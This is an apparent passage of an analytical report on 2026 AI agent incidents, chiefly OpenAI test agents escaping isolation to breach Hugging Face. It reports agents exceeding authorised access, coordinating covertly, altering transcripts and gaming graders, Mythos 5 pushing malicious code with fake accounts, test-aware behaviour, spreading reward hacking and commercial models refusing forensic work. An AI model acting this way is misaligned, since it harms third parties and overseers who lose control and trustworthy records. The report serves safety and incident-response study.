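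Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data and security, thinks few of them have updated their plans for AI incidents, though this is his professional impression and not a survey result (Hengesbaugh, 2026, *Thought for the week*). Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* cites a Grant Thornton figure that 20% of organisations have tested such a plan, but a company could count anything from an hour's discussion to a full drill as a test.

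The AI Security Institute's pause is stronger evidence than any of these because it followed a real incident and stopped real work. Companies that haven't had an incident have to try cancelling an agent's keys on a running system to learn how long it takes, because they can't learn that from a tabletop discussion.

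## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

A real incident in July 2026 showed how well OpenAI's incident response worked. Agents taking a hacking test at the company left their isolated environment, coordinated with each other and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times before that, first more than six weeks earlier, but the company didn't recognise its own part in the attack until four days after Hugging Face announced it.

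### Why accounts give different dates

Published accounts start anywhere from April to July because they include different events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave on 5 August and begins with a training run on 7 May. OpenAI's technical report, published three weeks after the talk, goes back to 20 April, when agents first left a file on a shared internal service. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May agents reached the internet through the service without permission.

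Agents also used other people's leaked credentials on Hugging Face's site on 13 May and 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May episode is connected to the July intrusion.

Hugging Face and OpenAI also give different start dates for the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's dates as 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the break-in from 11 July. The accounts are compatible because Hugging Face's dates include two days when the agents were preparing elsewhere. The first confidential data left Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and the delays below are measured from then.

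### What OpenAI knew before and after the break-in

| Date | What staff could see | Who knew | What OpenAI did | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | One internal team | No action that OpenAI has described | About 46 before |
| 27 June | Agents in the hacking test were scanning the internal network and using a shared service as a message board | On-call responders | Investigated and let the test continue | 14 before |
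| 5 July | Someone had taken administrator control of that service | Incident responders | Rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | 6 before |
| 16 July | An autonomous agent system had broken into Hugging Face | The public | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's data was affected | 5 after |
| 19 July | Internal accounts were behaving unusually | Security staff | Began stopping the tests | 8 after |

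The May observation was already an incident, even if the team knew of no harm. It also contradicted an assumption behind the later hacking tests, that the agents couldn't reach the internet. If OpenAI had treated that assumption as a claim in a safety case, one breach would have been enough to suspend the claim. A proportionate response would have been to tell the security team, search the logs for similar cases and keep hacking tests out of that environment until engineers had closed the route.

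The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. A hacking test sets off hacking alarms, so on-call staff would expect most of them to be harmless. But these responders already knew that agents meant to work alone were exchanging messages and using a shared service to reach other parts of the network. They could have paused the test and read some transcripts, losing a few days' results. Agents had taken administrator control of the service on 26 June, and a closer look might have revealed the takeover eight days sooner.

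On 5 July, after an outage, responders found the compromise. They took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials, and told the vendor about the flaw the next day. This would have been a good response to an ordinary break-in, but OpenAI's own agents were responsible, and the company resumed hacking tests two days later.

Two groups of colleagues had seen the message board by then, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Unlike United's warning about the Dulles approach in 1974, which failed to reach another airline, this warning failed to reach people within the same company.

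The blog post's timeline lists the rebuilt service under 8 July, but the technical report gives 01:16 on 6 July as the time it came back online. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, so the repair lasted about 47 hours, including only about a day after the hacking tests resumed. Before resuming the tests, OpenAI could have asked a separate team to try to break out of the rebuilt environment. It could also have restarted with a few agents and had someone watch them for the first day or two.

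Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July described a swarm of agents working from short-lived test environments, apparently built on a security research tool. OpenAI had been running agents on a hacking test that weekend, and knew that earlier agents had broken into its own service. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July (16 July, according to Willison), but only as a customer worried about its data. It would have been proportionate for OpenAI to search its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face, and sensible for any other developer running such tests that week to do the same.

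At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that finally led it to connect its agents to the intrusion. The alert concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. The next day, they contacted Hugging Face about credentials they had found and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its evidence.

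OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours after the break-in. Almost 54 days passed after the unauthorised internet access on 26 May before anyone began stopping the tests. A team had noticed that access at around the time it happened, so most of the 54-day delay came after detection. Better detectors would have shortened the delay only if somebody had also acted on the detections.

The June flag, the July outage alert, the break-in and the final alert all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Whether weekend staffing affected OpenAI's decisions is unknown.

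The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's public admission came on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, and didn't mention the earlier warnings, which became public in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI largely accepts this. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post, published the same day, that they "should have".

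### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face cut off the agents within about 58 hours of the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which an AI model sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. According to noze, several tools produced signals during the attack, but the signals weren't given higher priority and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

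Fifty-eight hours is short compared with the median of 14 days that Mandiant found for computer intrusions, but the agents also acted quickly. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The agents obtained credentials, private code and five datasets containing answers to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software.

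Hugging Face had one advantage over OpenAI in detecting unauthorised activity, because the agents were not allowed in its internal systems. At OpenAI, the agents had been instructed to hack, so a monitor had to distinguish authorised from unauthorised hacking.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

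### Three investigators and six days

Three days after OpenAI's admission, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that AI executives wanted a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their findings and OpenAI's report both appeared on 26 August.

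In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and declined to join.

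Many agents had tasks that they probably couldn't complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The early May episodes also began with tasks that agents couldn't complete because they lacked access to a file. Monitoring agents more closely on unsolved tasks would have covered most of the problems while leaving nearly four-fifths of the tasks under ordinary monitoring.

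The original plan gave the investigators two days at OpenAI's offices and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts over six days. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as later writing that their understanding had "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its account would probably have been misleading.

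OpenAI also limited the investigators to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. Nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The agreed questions left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The inquiry is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The public account of that decision comes from OpenAI, whose advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped check its key findings.

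The three investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, with about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, and checked what they could by hand, because there was too much material to read themselves. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, 1,300 transcripts would take three people about 11 years to read at 250 words a minute.

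GPT-5.6 Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which made some malicious acts look innocent. Because agents running on the same model had joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The shared model is a possible source of common-cause failure, and repeating the analysis with another developer's model would have reduced the risk. OpenAI could have done this without sending the transcripts outside the company by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did.

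Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the examined transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but careful ones would be harder to find, so the true share is probably higher. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither account makes clear whether they are. To check for missing records, the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the message-board activity.

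The investigators couldn't rerun the main model to test explanations for its behaviour, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. That was sensible containment, but it ruled out one of the best methods for investigating an AI agent.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement and think the inquiry sets an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought them in while it was still investigating, answered their questions and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, and they say that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They argue that they couldn't have done a comparable investigation in the time they had without AI.

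Jackson and Ford argue that a company with a financial interest in the outcome chose the investigators, their questions and their evidence. They also report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. Cotra agrees with the critics on one important point, that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering access.

The investigators also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They said this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't need an invitation, so it has less reason to worry about this. Six days is also much less than the weeks or months METR expects a full investigation to take.

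### Why the production safeguards were off

In OpenAI's public products, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, the model has standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI turned off the classifiers for the test because it wanted to measure its models' maximum hacking ability, which refusals would have hidden. The test environment also lacked the other two protections.

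This explanation is reasonable for the classifiers but much weaker for monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't reduce the agent's score. OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its actions. OpenAI says it had concentrated them on internal coding work and many of its main training runs, and hadn't extended them to the tests involved in the incident.

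OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so the result may be a poor guide to how they would perform on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also gave no false alarm rate. Staff had already received a genuine warning two weeks before the break-in, so another alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test.

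OpenAI also found in early experiments that its production instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to break into outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven might have achieved much less, since the attackers relied on each other's discoveries, but OpenAI would still have needed a monitor.

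### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

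On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue. The pause rule takes the opposite approach, but whether a similar flag would now force a pause depends on the severity OpenAI assigns it, and OpenAI was still developing its severity scale in August. Pausing the agents within an hour of detection would have been fast enough in July, since they took more than 11 hours to get from the first leaked data to running their own commands at Hugging Face. At their average pace on 11 July, though, they could still take about 320 actions in that hour.

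False alarms could undermine the rule. Suppose OpenAI runs 30,000 agents in a series of tests and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000. Staff would have to disprove 30 false alerts, each within half an hour. They might pause tests so often that researchers objected, or they might develop alarm fatigue.

OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given kind at once. In July, it began stopping the hacking tests on the day of the alert, but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version it had missed.

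The revised response plan will specify which observations staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It should make it harder for a team to keep a warning to itself, as happened in May, and it makes someone clearly responsible for decisions such as the one to resume tests on 7 July. OpenAI is also adding separate layers of network isolation and using its own models to look for ways out of the test environment.

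These changes have disrupted OpenAI's model training. The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Pausing hacking tests for a week in early July would have caused far less disruption.

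## Do the methods' assumptions hold for AI agents?

Most of what OpenAI changed after July, such as alarms that page someone at night and rules about who can stop a test, comes from methods that other industries already use. These methods should make AI agents safer if they made other complex systems safer and did so through features that agents share.

### How much credit the methods deserve

Flying is much safer than it was in 1974, when the TWA crew hit a mountain near Dulles, but monitoring and investigation account for only part of that improvement. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, and modern displays show pilots where the high ground is. These technologies would have saved lives even without crash investigations.

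The two causes are hard to separate, because investigations often lead to better machines. Soon after the Dulles crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the ground is too close. The device already existed, but the crash gave the FAA a reason to require it. In the late 1990s the US government and the airline industry set up a joint team to study safety data and choose the most useful improvements. The risk of death on US airlines fell by 83% in the ten years to 2008. According to the official account, the team's work, new aircraft and new regulations all contributed.

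Airlines in some regions have had several times as many accidents per flight as airlines elsewhere flying the same Boeing and Airbus models, so the aircraft can't be the only cause. But those airlines also differ in training, maintenance and airports. Outside aviation, the evidence is weaker. The teaching hospital that held 302 reviews in eight years kept having the same kinds of event.

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether some organisations are unusually good at avoiding accidents. A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which seemed to have far fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. They called these high-reliability organisations. Staff looked constantly for small signs of trouble, and in an emergency the person who knew most made the decision, whatever their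 rank. If those habits caused the low accident rates, an AI company could copy them.

Charles Perrow's theory, in contrast to high reliability theory, holds that accidents are unavoidable in some complicated systems. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support high reliability theory, but Sagan found a long series of close calls. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar base in Greenland. The bomber was there as a safeguard, to report whether the base was still standing. A nuclear explosion there would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

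Critics also object that the Berkeley group studied organisations with good safety records without comparing them to similar organisations with bad records, which might have had the same habits. Nobody has settled the dispute, partly because neither side says in advance what accident record would prove it wrong. Either way, the organisations in these studies mostly ran equipment that their staff understood well and had practised on for years. A company that copies the habits without that understanding may end up with a paperwork exercise like the Nimrod's safety case.

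The first premise is therefore probably true, but nobody knows how large the benefit was. Much of the benefit came from repairing machines that engineers understood better than anyone now understands a trained model.

### What the methods assume

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|
| People can specify unsafe behaviour | Alarm limits, shutdown systems, guards on an agent's actions |
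| The system behaves the same when someone is watching | Tests before release, replays after an incident |
| Safeguards and units fail independently | Layers of defence, fleets of separate machines |
| People can respond before harm spreads | Alarms, incident commanders |
| The system stays the same long enough for lessons to apply | Safety cases, investigations |

None of these assumptions holds perfectly in aviation either, so the important questions are how badly each one fails for agents and whether a method still works when it does.

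### Rules an agent can state but doesn't follow

Nobody can list every unsafe command an agent might issue. An incident in July 2026 exposed a different difficulty, because the rule in that case was easy to state. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

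*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed that run in a simulation. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

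The researchers compared six other models, and five of them also attacked often in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

An agent's statement that it understands the rules is therefore poor evidence of what it will do on a long task. Reading its reasoning may not be enough either, since Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, on bad evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite another incident, in which Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have let the behaviour pass because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it.

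A cruder rule that blocked outside connections would have stopped the attack, whatever the model believed about the maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the test internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

### Agents that recognise a test

In 96% of test episodes before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI published the finding in December 2026, and *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports it.

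Anthropic's audit of the same model, which examined the model's internal states as well as its words, found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

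Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested made covert behaviour more common and inserting such thoughts made it rarer. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which the same kind of change had at most small effects. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other episodes. The episodes may have differed in other ways, and the study found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably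 in a test where the right answer was to refuse, and then carried out the dangerous instruction.

Suppose, though, that suspicion really does lower the unsafe rate from 39% to 24%, and that some model suspects a test in 96% of tests and never in real use. Testers would measure

0.96 × 24% + 0.04 × 39% ≈ 25%

while customers would experience 39%. A longer test wouldn't correct this, because every extra episode has the same bias.

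A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated and used this as a reason to attack. A tester who dismisses bad behaviour because the model knew it was in a simulation could therefore miss a real danger, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing it on those grounds.

Pilots also follow the checklist more carefully with an examiner in the cockpit. Airlines partly avoid this problem by recording ordinary flights, and AI developers can monitor agents at work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and incident handling. So the weakness of tests is a reason to borrow more from other industries. But monitoring is getting harder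 too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Agents that copy each other

If one airliner's engine fails, the engines of other airliners usually keep running. But copies of an AI model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one copy will often mislead the rest. Agents that work together can also pass bad behaviour to one another.

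In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

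Suppose 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating on their own. If they acted independently, about one would cheat on average, and the chance that at least one would cheat is 1 − 0.93<sup>16</sup>, or 69%. If one agent cheats, the system accepts it, and the other 15 agents see it, about 14 of them cheat in the next round. A monitor designed for independent violations would badly underestimate the chance that most of a team breaks a rule at once.

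Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. Of the agents warned before acceptance, 20% cheated, compared with 82% of those warned afterward. A company could keep rejected work out of the shared record and delay acceptance until hidden tests have passed.

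The experiments are limited because about 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on a single OpenAI model, the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing models from different companies might therefore help, but an operator would have to test the models in its own setting, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

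OpenAI describes a similar case in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent stopped because running code on an outside company's system would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

Monitors may also share the agents' weaknesses. One frontier agent typically monitors another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A misunderstanding shared by both models could make them fail together, which is a common-cause failure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists independence between prevention, detection and mitigation among its lessons.

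### Whether people have time to respond

Agents can organise themselves before a company has time to hold a meeting. Wijk and colleagues found that over 50 agents joined the July message board and sent more than a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message. But the whole attack took days, and OpenAI's on-call staff had investigated a warning two weeks before the break-in, so people had enough time in July but used it badly.

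The time available to respond depends on how many steps the harm takes. Breaking into a company took thousands of actions, while an agent can delete a database or send a private file with one. More capable agents will probably need fewer steps. Engineers have dealt with shorter deadlines by automating the response. For example, a collision-avoidance system pulls an F-16 out of a dive without input from the pilot. But such systems need someone to specify a boundary in advance, so they are little help with a misleading email.

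### Lessons that outlast the model

The NTSB took about a year to publish its final report on the Washington collision, but the types of aircraft involved will fly for many years. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 incident in July 2026 and published its investigation in October. By mid-November, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of Mythos 5.2, which is two versions later.

A finding about one model's behaviour can therefore be out of date before the investigators finish. Findings about shared passwords, open network connections and who may stop a test last longer because they concern the company rather than the model. Some findings about behaviour also last. The gap between answers and actions appeared in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in Vaid's experiments every OpenAI model tested, old or new, cheated more after seeing an example of cheating that had been accepted.

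Investigators may also misjudge whether a problem has been fixed. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack the maintainer in AISI's replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement in newer models. If test awareness is the main cause, the behaviour could return in real use.

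### What security and software engineers can reply

Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt, hide and look for the weakest layer. Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that designers of modern web browsers assume an attacker will eventually break out of the sandbox, the isolated space where a browser runs untrusted code, so they add further layers and monitoring to limit the damage. This approach doesn't require listing every unsafe action or trusting that the opponent behaves the same when watched.

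It transfers well to tests, where an agent needs little access, but it's harder to apply to a deployed agent, which needs real passwords and permissions.

Software also leaves fuller records than a human crew. The cockpit recorder at JFK kept only two hours of sound. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. The search followed incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to review them. Claude's review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

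The search also shows that people can miss an incident even when the record is complete. An earlier search covered only the 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed a set in which models also had access, including an incident from January. Nobody had looked at that record for months because they relied on an assumption about access that the mistake had made false. Records can also be false, and agents had altered parts of 7% of OpenAI transcripts.

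Investigators can replay an incident involving an AI agent, change one fact and see what happens. AISI did this 16 times, but the NTSB can't do it with a real crew. Replays work less well when the model recognises them. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it so often recognised the simulation.

The last advantage is that a repair can reach every copy of a model at once, whereas each pilot has to learn a lesson separately. This works for a model that runs on its developer's machines, but nobody can recall copies of a model whose weights are public. A bad repair also reaches every copy, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update, so staged release still matters.

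### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

Horatau reads the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents write access to a shared service, and many of them logged in as the same user. They needed no special skill to leave each other messages there. The clean-up after the first break-in left behind material that another model later used to regain control. The other incidents fit this reading, since a configuration mistake connected Anthropic's models to the internet and AISI deliberately left its test connected.

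Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that developers have to fix the training itself, and that nobody knows how to do that.

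OpenAI's findings give this reading some support. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI is now adding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

Earlier cases are more mixed. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in April that an early version of Mythos had escaped from its sandbox. Testers had told it to try, so the escape is evidence of its skill but provides little evidence about its goals. In May, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had bypassed its restrictions to post results on a public site, though it had been told to post them internally. This is better evidence of a problem with the model.

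Two comparisons suggest that an agent's behaviour depends on both its surroundings and the model. OpenAI kept the model the same but gave it the instructions and software of its public product, which could cut break-ins to infrastructure more than 100-fold. When UK AISI kept the situation the same and changed the model, Mythos 5 attacked every time and Opus 5.5 never did, although awareness of being tested may explain some of the difference. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) therefore treats secure test environments as essential however well a model behaves, and studies the model's behaviour as a separate cause.

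A rough calculation shows why it matters which reading is right. The expected number of escapes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. If agents make 1,000 attempts a month and one in 1,000 succeeds, there will be one escape a month on average. Better isolation that cuts the chance of success tenfold would reduce this to one every ten months. But if agents' growing skill doubles that chance every six months, the benefit will be gone after about 20 months unless engineers keep improving the isolation. Training that cuts the number of attempts tenfold would help just as much at first, and greater skill wouldn't by itself cancel that reduction, although the next model might make more attempts again.

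If the security reading is right, escapes should become rare at companies that isolate their agents properly, even as models improve, and the remaining ones should happen mostly at careless companies. If Cotra is right, agents should keep escaping by routes nobody had thought of. They should also show the same tendency in everyday work where there is nothing to escape from, for example by faking results.

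Counting only successful escapes would provide evidence slowly, since a company with good isolation could have agents that try to get out every day and fail. Developers could learn more by publishing how many attempts their safeguards block per million tasks, separately for each model. These blocked attempts are near misses, which the state laws mostly don't require anyone to report. The count should come from ordinary work, since a model that recognises a test might not try to escape.
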